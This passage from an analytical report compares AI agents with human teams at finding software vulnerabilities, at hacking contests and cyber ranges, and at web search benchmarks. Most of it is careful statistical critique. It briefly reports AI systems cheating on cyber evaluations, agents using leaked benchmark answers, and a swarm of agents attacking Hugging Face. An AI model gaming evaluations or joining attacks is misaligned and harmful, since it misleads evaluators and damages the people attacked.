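Together the two methods found 142 different flaws in this area, which would leave about 90 undiscovered. This estimate is only illustrative, partly because 133 is simply half of 266. Even if the formula fit the data perfectly, an overlap of only 12 means the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 150 to 300.

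The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but some are much harder to find than others, so it can undercount them. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 1,000 hard ones, and each method finds a random half of the easy ones and none of the hard ones. Each list then has 50 flaws, about 25 appear on both, and the formula gives a total of about 100 when the real number is 1,100. Using the same model for both methods makes the undercount worse, because they probably overlook the same flaws.

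Other errors push the estimate up. Two methods rarely produce the same invalid report, so invalid reports lengthen the lists without adding to the overlap. If three of the separate agents' 21 finds were invalid, the estimate would fall from 230 to 200. The two sides may also have concentrated on different files within the core directories, which would make the overlap too small. A tester could reduce these problems by giving both sides the same files and comparing agents with human auditors, who are less likely to miss the same vulnerabilities as a model.

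The total number of flaws in a program is usually unknown, but organisers who plant flaws can measure what share of those a system finds. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven finalist teams entered automated systems that combined language models with older bug-finding tools. Together, the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. No single system did that well. No human team worked on the same flaws under the same conditions, so the 77% can't be compared with human performance either.

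The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. If they found 77% of the real flaws too, the programs contained about 23 of them. But many people have already missed the real flaws in popular software, so these are probably harder to find than planted ones, and 23 is probably too low.

### What counts as a find

The number of vulnerabilities found can differ enormously depending on what is counted. A claim to have found 1,000 can refer to vulnerabilities that a model has flagged as possible or to ones that people have confirmed. A stricter count would include only those that are new, or severe, or that the software's maintainers have fixed.

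Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives figures for several of these stages. In April 2026 the company began using Mythos Preview, with about 50 partners, to find flaws in important software. It also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, mostly by running many agents in parallel, and reported these results in May:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities of any severity | 23,019 |
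| Those the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Those that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked ones that proved valid | 1,587 |
| Checked ones that were valid and severe | 1,094 |
| Severe ones Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Severe ones that maintainers had fixed | 75 |

Six independent security firms did most of the checking, reproducing each flaw and rating its severity again. Of the flaws checked, 91% were valid, and 62% were both valid and severe. Anthropic therefore expects about 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws to be severe. That projection assumes that the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones, which may not be true if the firms began with the most convincing reports.

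The number of fixes reflects the maintainers' workload more than the model's ability. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Severe flaws took two weeks to fix on average. Software companies usually wait up to 90 days before publishing details of a flaw, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing the fix. A fix is still useful evidence because the people who know the software best have agreed that something was wrong.

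The dashboard text that Openwall (2026) quotes covers flaws of every severity. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97 that maintainers had fixed. It had sent 1,129 of the reported flaws without a human check, at the maintainers' request.

The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of fixes suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. He also rejected the widespread belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Withholding details of unfixed flaws is normal practice and protects users, but it prevents outsiders from checking a company's claims when it makes them.

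About five months after the project began, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had reached the ledger. Maintainers had fixed 202 of these, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245 and marked two as duplicates. Garrity also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, more than twice as many as the ledger.

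Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that 91% of its findings are valid, because withdrawals outnumber fixes. The ledger doesn't settle this. Withdrawn and duplicate findings make up 9% of all entries but 55% of those with a final result, perhaps because rejecting a bad report takes less time than fixing a real flaw. The share of valid findings will depend far more on the 2,096 reports still awaiting a result. It is also unclear how many of the withdrawn reports a person had checked before they were sent.

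The ledger gives clearer evidence that Claude overrates severity. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% of Claude's severe ratings, close to the 62% that passed the security firms' checks. Counting severe flaws using Claude's ratings would considerably overstate the result.

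A finding can also be real but not new. Garrity found that maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. Other findings turn out not to be vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the download tool curl, looked into five findings by Mythos and concluded that one was a vulnerability, one was a harmless bug and three were false alarms.

It also matters who checks the flaws. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* programme, engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits reproduce each flaw, remove duplicates and reassess the severity before contacting maintainers. In the forum experiment, an AI arbiter approved the 266 finds, and it may have been as lenient as the AI verifiers in TeamBench. An expert could usefully estimate how many were valid by rechecking even 30 of them.

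Unchecked reports use up maintainers' time. Tom's Hardware quotes the Linux maintainer Jakub Kicinski, who estimated that between a third and a half of 648 recent networking changes were low-priority AI-driven work and said his team was "completely overwhelmed". Clubic's *L'IA d'OpenAI découvre 948 failles dans Linux* reports that Google suspended part of its reward programme for open-source flaws in October 2026 because it was receiving so many invalid automated reports.

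### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI's largest published search also began with many possible flaws, but its agents tested them before people had to. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the run, which took place in mid-October 2026. Some agents chose the 7% of the Linux kernel that seemed most relevant to security. Others searched that code and listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. More agents then tried to reproduce each flaw on isolated virtual machines (simulated computers), and succeeded with 1,724 in 30 hours.

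The agents next tested whether the most promising flaws would let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. They produced 1,169 working demonstrations of 948 distinct flaws. Counting demonstrations instead of flaws would have raised the total by 23%. The run cost $1,213,430 in computing, or about $1,280 per flaw.

A working demonstration is strong evidence that a flaw exists, because it either gives the user control or it doesn't, but it can still mislead someone counting flaws. In an earlier run, the agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of them relied on an unknown flaw instead of the one the agent was supposed to test. OpenAI then added an independent check for this, and its researchers review every flaw before reporting it.

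Ten days after the run began, Linux maintainers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws, had fixes waiting for another 43, and were discussing 299 in public, so at most 43% had any outside confirmation. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* suggests, based on the early fixes, that some of the flaws were not new. Clubic reports that OpenAI hadn't said how many of its proposed fixes the maintainers had accepted, and that some early versions of those fixes risked slowing the kernel or left related flaws in place.

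ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 severe flaws in Firefox and that Mozilla, the browser's developer, has fixed them. Mozilla also found and fixed 271 flaws while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. Mozilla judged both sets of findings real enough to change its own product, which is better evidence than a much longer list of unchecked reports.

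The agents in the Linux run were a coordinated group because they divided the work and passed results from stage to stage. But OpenAI didn't report a comparison with agents that each did all the stages alone, so the run can't show a coordination gain. An earlier model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had produced demonstrations for 24 flaws, according to TechRadar. Much of the increase to 948 may come from the better model or a larger budget.

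### Looking for a human reference

The age of a flaw is an informal measure of how hard it is for people to find. Anthropic reports that many of the flaws Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old, and that the oldest had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Age is weaker evidence when nobody has read the code since it was written, as can happen with an old driver. The OpenBSD flaw is stronger evidence because OpenBSD's developers are known for auditing their code.

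A more direct comparison is between one expert's results with and without AI. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026) quotes Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, who used Claude to find several serious Linux flaws. He said that he had "never found" a flaw of this kind himself and that they are very hard to find. This suggests that an expert with an AI model can find flaws the same expert couldn't find alone, but it doesn't compare the model with a team of kernel specialists.

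Bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws, come closer to measuring what a whole field can do. Google's kernelCTF programme pays people who can take control of a specially protected version of Linux. In 2026 it accepted 26 previously unknown flaws that allowed this. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents found 21 in an adapted version of the same system in 112 hours, using $32,936 of computing, which is close to the number Google accepted from everyone else that year.

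The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Google had not accepted the agents' 21 flaws. Nobody knows how many hours people spent on the 26, or how many other flaws they found and kept to themselves or sold elsewhere. Some of them probably used AI as well. Bounty records show only the flaws people chose to submit for the money on offer, which may be far fewer than they could find if paid to search full-time.

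Bounties also give a misleading value for large numbers of flaws. Two hacking contests have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for a flaw like those in OpenAI's Linux run, and OpenAI used these prices to value all 948 at between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. The contests bought only a few flaws at those prices, and no buyer has offered to pay as much for hundreds. Wages are a better basis for comparing costs. At $100 an hour, $1,280 would pay a specialist for about 13 hours, so people would cost less only if they could find and demonstrate a flaw in less time. The agents' full cost would also include the researchers who checked their work.

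The price of computing is likely to fall. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, OpenAI's $1.2 million search would cost about $76,000 after two years, while the specialist's wages would stay about the same.

Commissioned audits would be a better human reference, since the client knows who did the work and how long it took. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems with Mythos Preview and considers the model's rate of false alarms better than that of human testers, but Anthropic gives no figures for either rate. Researchers could hire auditors to examine the 15 projects from the forum experiment, then have judges check the auditors' and agents' lists of flaws without knowing who wrote which. This would also show how many serious flaws the auditors found that the agents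 missed.

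## Hacking contests and attack exercises with human teams

In hacking contests, human teams compete against the clock for a fixed number of points, which provides much of what a comparison with hired auditors would need. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), the organisers hide short pieces of text, called flags, in deliberately vulnerable programs or websites. A team that breaks in can read the flag and submit it for points. Unlike in a search for unknown flaws, the organisers know how many flags there are, and there is no dispute about whether a find is real.

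Most CTFs are "Jeopardy-style", with a board of separate challenges in areas such as cryptography and web security. These suit groups of agents, since each agent can work on a different challenge. In attack-defence contests, teams attack each other's systems while protecting their own. Researchers also build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must complete a long sequence of steps.

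### The NeuroGrid contest

In November 2025 the training company Hack The Box gave human-only teams and teams that used AI agents 72 hours to work on the same 36 challenges. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares the 958 human teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge.

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate relative to human teams |
|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times as high |
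| Top 25% of each side | 2.84 times |
| Top 10% of each side | 2.3 times |
| Top 5% of each side | 1.69 times |
| Best team on each side | 32 challenges against 36 |

The AI teams are clearly superhuman by the measure in the first row, but the last row shows that a human team beat all of them. The first row is useful to an employer who wants to know what a typical team can do, while the last row is the relevant one for a claim that AI is better than every human team.

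The figure of 3.2 is also higher than a simple count of solved challenges would give. For each challenge, Hack The Box divided the share of AI teams that solved it by the share of human teams that did, then averaged these ratios. If 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve one challenge, and 4% and 1% solve another, the ratios are 2 and 4, which average 3. But the average AI team solves only 2.1 times as many challenges as the average human team.

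Only 441 of the 958 human teams (46%) completed at least one challenge, compared with 87 of the 120 AI teams (about 73%). Among teams that completed at least one, the AI teams solved an average of 27% of the challenges and the human teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7. Including the teams that solved none lowers the averages to about 20% for AI teams and 7% for human teams, and raises the ratio to 2.7.

The comparison between the two best teams has its own bias in favour of the humans, because there were eight times as many human teams. If the two sides had been equally good, the best of all 1,078 teams would have been human 89% of the time. The top 5% is also a small group, with about six AI teams and 48 human teams.

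The best human team solved all 36 challenges. The AI teams solved 33 between them, only one more than the best AI team solved alone. Running another hundred AI teams of the same kind might therefore have added very little.

Hack The Box reports that AI teams in the top 5% solved challenges about four times as fast as human teams in the top 5%. Across all teams, it reports that the AI teams were 43% faster, whereas Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average. Whichever is right, the overall figure counts only teams that solved a challenge, so weak AI teams that solved it slowly lower the AI side's speed, but weak human teams that never solved it don't affect the human side's.

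### Who entered, and who was helping the agents

Participants were not randomly assigned to the human and AI contests. Anyone could sign up for the human contest out of curiosity and leave after one failed attempt. Entering the AI contest meant connecting an agent to the organisers' software, which would have put off many beginners, and the top three teams shared $50,000 in AI credits. Some of the AI teams' lead may therefore be due to the people who entered rather than the agents. Organisers could separate the two effects by randomly choosing which willing teams may use agents.

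The AI teams also had human supervisors. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes how one entrant finished fifth, with 38 of 45 flags. He solved nothing by hand and calls his role "purely supervisory", but he divided the challenges among six machines, changed models when one stopped making progress, and encouraged agents to try new approaches when they gave up. He also worked more interactively with an agent on five challenges. He blames his result partly on trying to save money and using one of his strongest models only on the last day.

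When a person supervises the agents, the AI side is a human-AI team. A loss is then stronger evidence against the claim that AI is superhuman, because the agents lost even with human help, and a win is weaker evidence for it. This assumes the supervisor helps, but *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) finds that poor prompting and gaps in people's knowledge often hold back human-AI teams, which is one reason it also tests agents that work alone.

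0ca's machines were also closer to separate copies than to a coordinated group. NeuroGrid ranked whole entries, regardless of how their owners had built them, so its results can't show that coordination improved performance.

### How CAI came first at NeuroGrid

Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI* that CAI, an AI system developed by their company, Alias Robotics, took first place and the $50,000 prize in a NeuroGrid contest. CAI came first among 155 AI teams. Human teams competed on the same challenges but had a separate scoreboard, which is why a human team is also said to have won.

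The scores are also consistent with CAI being Hack The Box's best AI team. Some challenges had more than one flag, for a total of 45. CAI missed four flags and captured the other 41, while the best AI team missed four challenges. On a combined scoreboard, CAI would have finished second at best.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also claim that CAI was over 20 times as fast as human teams at NeuroGrid, because it reached 10,517 points in 64 minutes and the human teams needed more than 24 hours. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they attribute the time of more than 24 hours to 0ca, another entrant in the AI contest, who had begun with a free model.

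CAI did compete directly with human teams in four other contests in 2025:

| Contest | Teams | Best rank | Final rank | When CAI took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans | 163 | 6th | 21st | first 3 hours |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 | 22nd | 859th | 3 of 72 hours |
| Dragos OT | over 1,200 | 1st | 6th | first 24 of 48 hours |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 | 14th | 21st | from day 51 of 64 |

CAI's final ranks understate what it could do, because its operators paused it while other teams went on scoring, but its best ranks overstate it, because a rank after three hours of a three-day contest mostly measures speed. Dragos OT, a contest about industrial control systems, gives the best idea of what would have happened without the pauses. CAI led after seven hours but scored its last points at about hour 20, nearly four hours before its operators stopped it, and five human teams finished ahead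 of it. It might have scored some more points without the pause, but it had already run out of challenges that it could easily solve.

The speed claims also depend on which human teams CAI is compared with. At Dragos, CAI gained its first 10,000 points at a rate 37% higher than the average of five top human teams. One of those teams was very slow, and without it the lead falls to 18%. CAI's lead over the fastest human team was 3%, or ten minutes.

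Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, define cybersecurity superintelligence as AI that surpasses the best humans across virtually all areas of the field, under real-world constraints. They say they are documenting its emergence and cite the first place in NeuroGrid as validation. But that win was over other AI systems, so it can't show that the system surpasses the best humans, and a human team scored higher on the same challenges.

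Their timings on 54 challenges don't support the claim either. CAI was 11 times as fast as the human experts in total, but the humans were faster at cryptography and at exploiting programs, and on the two hardest of five difficulty levels. The total also looks unreliable. The human times add up to nearly ten days for the "very easy" challenges and only seven hours for the "easy" ones, which suggests that some of the times include periods when nobody was working.

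### Fast starts and final places

Other AI systems have also started contests quickly and then stalled. In June 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in an invitation-only contest with about 180 teams from large technology companies. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th. In PlaidCTF, a harder contest that year, it solved none of the challenges.

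An AI agent can also finish in a high percentile when many human teams did better. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the year's hardest contests, ahead of 93% of the entrants. It placed just below the team ranked third in the world and just above the team ranked seventh. This is weak evidence of world-class performance, because 23 other teams finished ahead of both GPT-5 and the third-ranked team. Strong teams may have sent only a few members or stopped early, so their places in one contest are a poor measure of their full ability.

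### Contests in 2026

The most direct contest between a group of agents and human teams took place in April 2026 at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, where teams had to protect a computer network from professional hackers for two days. Anthropic entered a team of up to 32 agents that worked with little human help, according to the New York Times report *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (The Star, 2026). The agents finished seventh against ten teams of eight students that had each won a regional contest.

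The agents performed slightly below the median finalist, well below the best team, and probably far above a typical student team. Two of the professionals attacked the agents while others attacked the students, so the agents may have faced tougher or easier opponents than the students did. Those two also relied heavily on Anthropic's own Claude Code. There is no result for a single agent, or for 32 agents that couldn't communicate, so nobody can tell whether working as a group helped.

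In July an AI entrant did worse at Codegate, an international contest in Seoul. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reports that it came 18th in the general division. *Mind against machine* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes it as an autonomous agent that entered as a special guest. The human teams had qualified from more than 3,300 participants over a period of months, so 18th place in this final is a better result than 18th place in an open contest.

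Human-only teams are becoming harder to find for comparison. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports on a later Hack The Box contest in which 17 of the top 25 teams had an AI agent. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024. Hack The Box doesn't claim that the agents caused the increase, because the challenges and entrants had also changed, and strong teams may be quicker to adopt new tools.

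DEF CON, the best-known hacking conference, changed its rules on AI in 2026. *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록* (이) reports that the organisers penalised teams that solved challenges with AI alone in the May qualifier, which 686 teams entered. The 12 finalists in August could use AI without limits. The final was an attack-defence contest, the format that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recommend because they consider Jeopardy-style contests too easy for AI. At the same conference, the company AUTOCRYPT won a smaller car-hacking contest against 83 teams. Its team members ran several agents at once and reviewed their findings. AUTOCRYPT (2026) says the team solved everything in 25 of the 50 hours allowed, but there is no result for the same people without agents.

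These finals show what people and agents can do together, so their scores can't serve as a human reference for agents alone. Contests that exclude AI can still provide that reference. EPFL, a Swiss university, banned AI from its LakeCTF final, where ten teams had eight hours for about 20 challenges. An organiser could give agents the same challenges afterwards if nobody had published the solutions.

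### Reverse engineering and the one-point margin

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, October 2026) gave AI agents two reverse engineering tasks that 48 people had already done in an earlier experiment, whereas contests compare whoever happens to enter. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. Each task had seven facts to discover, worth one point each. The agents had the same kind of tools as the people, and each agent tried each task five times.

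The human reference was the ten people with the best ratio of points to time on that task, but the comparison with the agents used points alone. This selection can raise the reference by favoring people who were lucky on that task, or lower it by excluding people who scored more points but took longer.

Doria and colleagues wanted to know whether the agents were as good as the top humans. An ordinary statistical test can't show this, because a small study may fail to find a difference even if a large one exists. They used a non-inferiority test, which asks whether the data rule out a deficit larger than a chosen margin. They set the margin at one point. With

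D = agents' average score − top humans' average score

the test tries to reject the possibility that D is −1 or lower. The researchers calculate a lower bound for D with 95% confidence. If the bound is above −1, the agents are "non-inferior".

On the first task, RPC, the three models that the study classes as frontier averaged 5.20 points and the top humans averaged 6.70. The difference was −1.50, with a lower bound of −2.21, so the agents failed the test. On the second task, Secrets, the agents averaged 5.07 points and the top humans averaged 5.50. The difference was −0.43, with a lower bound of −0.92, so the agents narrowly passed.

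This "frontier" group is not a coordinated group. The agents worked separately and never saw each other's findings, and the researchers averaged their scores afterwards. One weak model therefore lowered the average a great deal:

| | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten humans | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Average of the three frontier models | 5.2 | 5.1 |

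Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the oldest of the three, the RPC average would be 6.7, the same as the top humans'. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, which anyone can download, each passed the test on both tasks. The average of the three frontier agents doesn't predict how they would score as a real team. A team of the three frontier agents might have done about as well as its best member, or lost points by adopting a wrong answer.

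Passing also doesn't make an agent superhuman, since a non-inferior agent may be slightly worse than the humans. To claim superiority, the lower bound must be above zero. RPC could hardly show superiority because the top humans scored within 0.3 points of the maximum. On Secrets, the published averages and spreads imply a lower bound of about +0.1 for GPT-5.5 Pro, which would be just enough, but correcting for the testing of three strong models would probably lower it to zero or below.

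The evidence on speed is stronger. The three successful models needed about 11 minutes per task, while the top humans took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets. With a 15-minute limit, the agents would probably have won easily. But both programs were small. Doria and colleagues estimate that up to 39% of the real programs in some categories are too long for even a model with a million-token context window to read at once, and they didn't test whether several agents could handle such programs by dividing the reading.

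### A network attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests longer attacks on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company's network. The attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 the model became the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

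AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, though ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take humans 20 hours, but has not measured this. It has timed people on over a third of the shorter tasks in a different set of tests, with only a few human times for the longest of those. There is no human completion rate for the range to compare with the model's 6 in 10. A skilled person might always finish in 15 hours, or might get stuck at step 20 and give up. Until human teams attempt the range, the results show that a model can do something AISI considers hard for people, but not whether it outperforms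 them.

The range is also easier than a real network because the attacker starts with access, nobody is defending, and setting off an alarm has no penalty. At a success rate of 3 in 10, five separate attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success on the range. On a defended network, the first failed attempt could alert the defenders and spoil the other four, so agents that coordinate might do better there, and many separate ones might do worse. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges. It also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so testers need to check how a model reached its score.

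AISI's results are for individual models, not groups. Agents have coordinated attacks on a far larger scale outside any designed test. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* reports that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. No human team attempted the same attack, so the incident can't show whether the agents were better at it than people.

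## Searching for information and for solutions

"Search" can mean finding a fact that is already written down in a huge collection of documents, such as the name of a company's first accountant. It can also mean finding a proof, program or design that nobody has written yet, among all the possible ones. Hunting for vulnerabilities is closer to the first kind of search, because the flaw is already in the code.

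A larger group of agents can search more places at once, which helps in finding both information and solutions. Agents can divide a collection of documents among themselves because it is finite, whereas a search for a proof has endless candidates, and none will work if the statement is false.

### Twenty agents and a thousand places

Suppose a fact is in one of 1,000 places, and each of 20 agents has time to look in 50. Together they have just enough time to check every place once.

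| How the agents choose | Places they cover | Chance of finding the fact |
|---|---|---|
| They divide the list | 1,000 | 100% |
| Each picks 50 at random | about 640 | 64% |
| All start at the top | 50 | 5% |

An agent that picks at random misses any given place 95% of the time. All 20 agents miss it 0.95^20 = 36% of the time, so there is a 64% chance that at least one looks there. Dividing the list therefore gives a coordination gain of 36 percentage points over agents choosing at random, and 95 percentage points over agents all following the same order.

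Copies of one model probably fall between these two cases, because they tend to make similar choices. If all 20 picked at random from the same 200 favourite places, they would cover nearly all of those 200, or about 20% of the total, and none of the other 800. They would usually find a fact in one of the favourite places but miss an obscure one found only elsewhere.

This gain takes very little communication. One message at the start is enough, giving places 1 to 50 to the first agent, 51 to 100 to the next and so on. A larger budget can also achieve most of the gain without coordination, since 59 agents choosing at random would cover 95% of the places and 90 would cover 99%. Coordination on a job like this therefore mainly saves the money that the extra agents would cost.

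### When the list doesn't divide

Many searches can't be fully planned at the start, because each clue only shows what to look for next. Suppose an answer lies at the end of a chain of five clues, each hidden somewhere among the 1,000 places. An agent can check one place a minute and can recognise a clue only if it knows the previous one. Twenty agents that divide the list and announce every find need about 25 minutes per clue, or two hours in all. An agent working alone needs about 42 hours on average. If 20 agents searched separately, the luckiest would need about 22 hours, so sharing the clues makes the group roughly ten times as fast.

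The advantage disappears if each clue gives the exact location of the next. One agent can then follow the chain in five steps, and the other 19 have nothing useful to do.

Dividing the list also helps less when the answer is hard to recognise. If an agent reading the right page notices the fact only half the time, a group that checks every page once succeeds 50% of the time. A group whose agents choose pages at random succeeds 40% of the time, because several agents may read the right page and one may notice what another missed. The gain from coordination falls from 36 percentage points to 10. This assumes that agents miss things independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model.

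False alarms are another problem. If a group searches 1,000 pages, only one of which has the right answer, and 1% of the others look right, it will return about ten wrong answers along with the right one, and someone will have to tell them apart.

When agents search for solutions, there are usually far too many possibilities to divide among them and check one by one. An argument with ten steps and 20 plausible moves at each step has about ten trillion versions. Ten thousand agents that each checked one version a second would need 32 years to try them all. The agents therefore have to judge which directions are promising, and a message that rules out a whole family of approaches can help more than any way of dividing the list.

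### How a lead agent and helpers find facts

Real questions seldom come already divided into separate searches, so a lead agent has to divide them. To find out which of a country's mayors once played professional football, it might first send a helper to find a list of mayors, then give each region to a different helper. The helpers read whole pages and return short summaries. The lead compares the summaries, finds that two regions are missing and sends a helper to search them.

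Understanding AI suggests that dividing the reading may also get around the limit on how much text one model can read at once. But a helper may leave out a detail that only the lead could have recognized as important.

Newer systems also spend less time waiting. If four helpers finish in five minutes and a fifth takes 20, a lead agent that waits for the whole batch leaves the first four results unused for 15 minutes. With asynchronous helpers, the lead can use each result as it arrives. The newsletter Natural 20 reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 got its best group result on BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of finding obscure facts, with asynchronous helpers. It also reports that groups offered better trade-offs between score and waiting time than single agents.

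### Scores on BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find and easy to check. R&D World (2026) collected the scores for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 from Anthropic's system cards, and Anthropic gives those for Opus 4.6 in a revised card:

| Model, newest first | Single agent | Group | Reduction in questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |
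| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 17% |

The Mythos 5 group answered about 67 more questions than the single agent, too many to be due to chance. A group of Opus 4.8 agents did about as well as a single agent running on Mythos 5, a stronger model.

These leads may come from reading more rather than from coordinating. According to Anthropic's launch announcement for Opus 4.6, the single agent was limited to 10 million tokens per question. According to the corrected card for Opus 4.8, the groups had an unlimited token budget. Unlimited tokens could also explain why groups still helped when a single agent already scored above 80%, whereas Kim, Gu and colleagues found little benefit above about 45% in experiments with equal budgets.

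An AI system can score higher on BrowseComp by making several attempts at each question, even with no communication between the attempts. When OpenAI introduced the test in 2025, it had its Deep Research system answer each question up to 64 times and then chose among the answers, which improved the score by 15–25% over a single attempt. A fair baseline for the Mythos 5 group would therefore also need a rule for choosing among the separate agents' answers.

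Agents on the open web can also find leaked answers. When Anthropic rechecked its Opus 4.6 runs, it found unintended solutions that its earlier check had missed, three by the single agent and 11 by the group. It marked the single agent's three as wrong but let the group retry its 11 with the leaks removed, and the group got eight right. A retry could have raised the single agent's score by at most 0.24 points, so the uneven treatment doesn't explain the group's lead. But agents that read more pages have more chances to find leaked answers.

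DeepSearchQA, a Google DeepMind benchmark, suits groups even better because many of its questions ask for a complete list. Anthropic tested groups on it for Opus 4.6. Coverage matters for the F1 score. If the right answer has 40 items, a single agent that finds 20 of them with no mistakes scores 0.67, while a group that finds 38 but adds six wrong items scores 0.90. Someone who needs a list with no errors might still prefer the shorter one, so reports of results should also give the share of perfect lists.

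### People with a two-hour limit

OpenAI also measured human performance on BrowseComp. It gave 1,255 of the questions to people from the same pool of trainers who had written them, though nobody answered their own. They couldn't use AI and could give up after two hours. They answered 29% of the questions and gave up on the rest. Of their answers, 86% matched the official ones, so they got about 25% of all the questions right, compared with 93% for the Mythos 5 group.

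This is good evidence that the group does better than one person working for two hours, but weak evidence that it does better than a human team, because a time limit restricts one reader far more than several who share the reading. One of OpenAI's sample questions asks for a paper from a particular conference over a six-year period, given where two of its authors studied. The answer is easy to check, but finding it may mean going through thousands of papers and looking up their authors. At one paper a minute, one person can check 120 in two hours, while 20 people who split the papers can check 2,400.

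Combining the individuals' results afterwards wouldn't fix this, because twenty people who each start with the most recent conference and give up after two hours would mostly read the same papers. A better reference for a group of agents is a research team that can divide the list and has the same deadline and a stated budget. If the claim is that the agents outperform experts, the team should be made up of professional researchers or librarians.

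### The Navier–Stokes proof

The best-known search for a solution by a group of agents is OpenAI's attack on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. For a fluid of constant density, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇ · u = 0

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure (divided by the density), ν its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) and f any outside force. The question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. If it can, the equations stop describing a real fluid at that point.

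In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. A solver can prove any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that fluid motion with no outside force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space (A) or in a pattern that repeats (B). Statements C and D say that the motion can break down in those same two settings, and they allow a smooth outside force.

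OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims a proof of C and D. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that becomes thinner and faster until its speed is infinite, while its energy stays finite. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a proof for the "forced" problem. The result satisfies the prize's wording but leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

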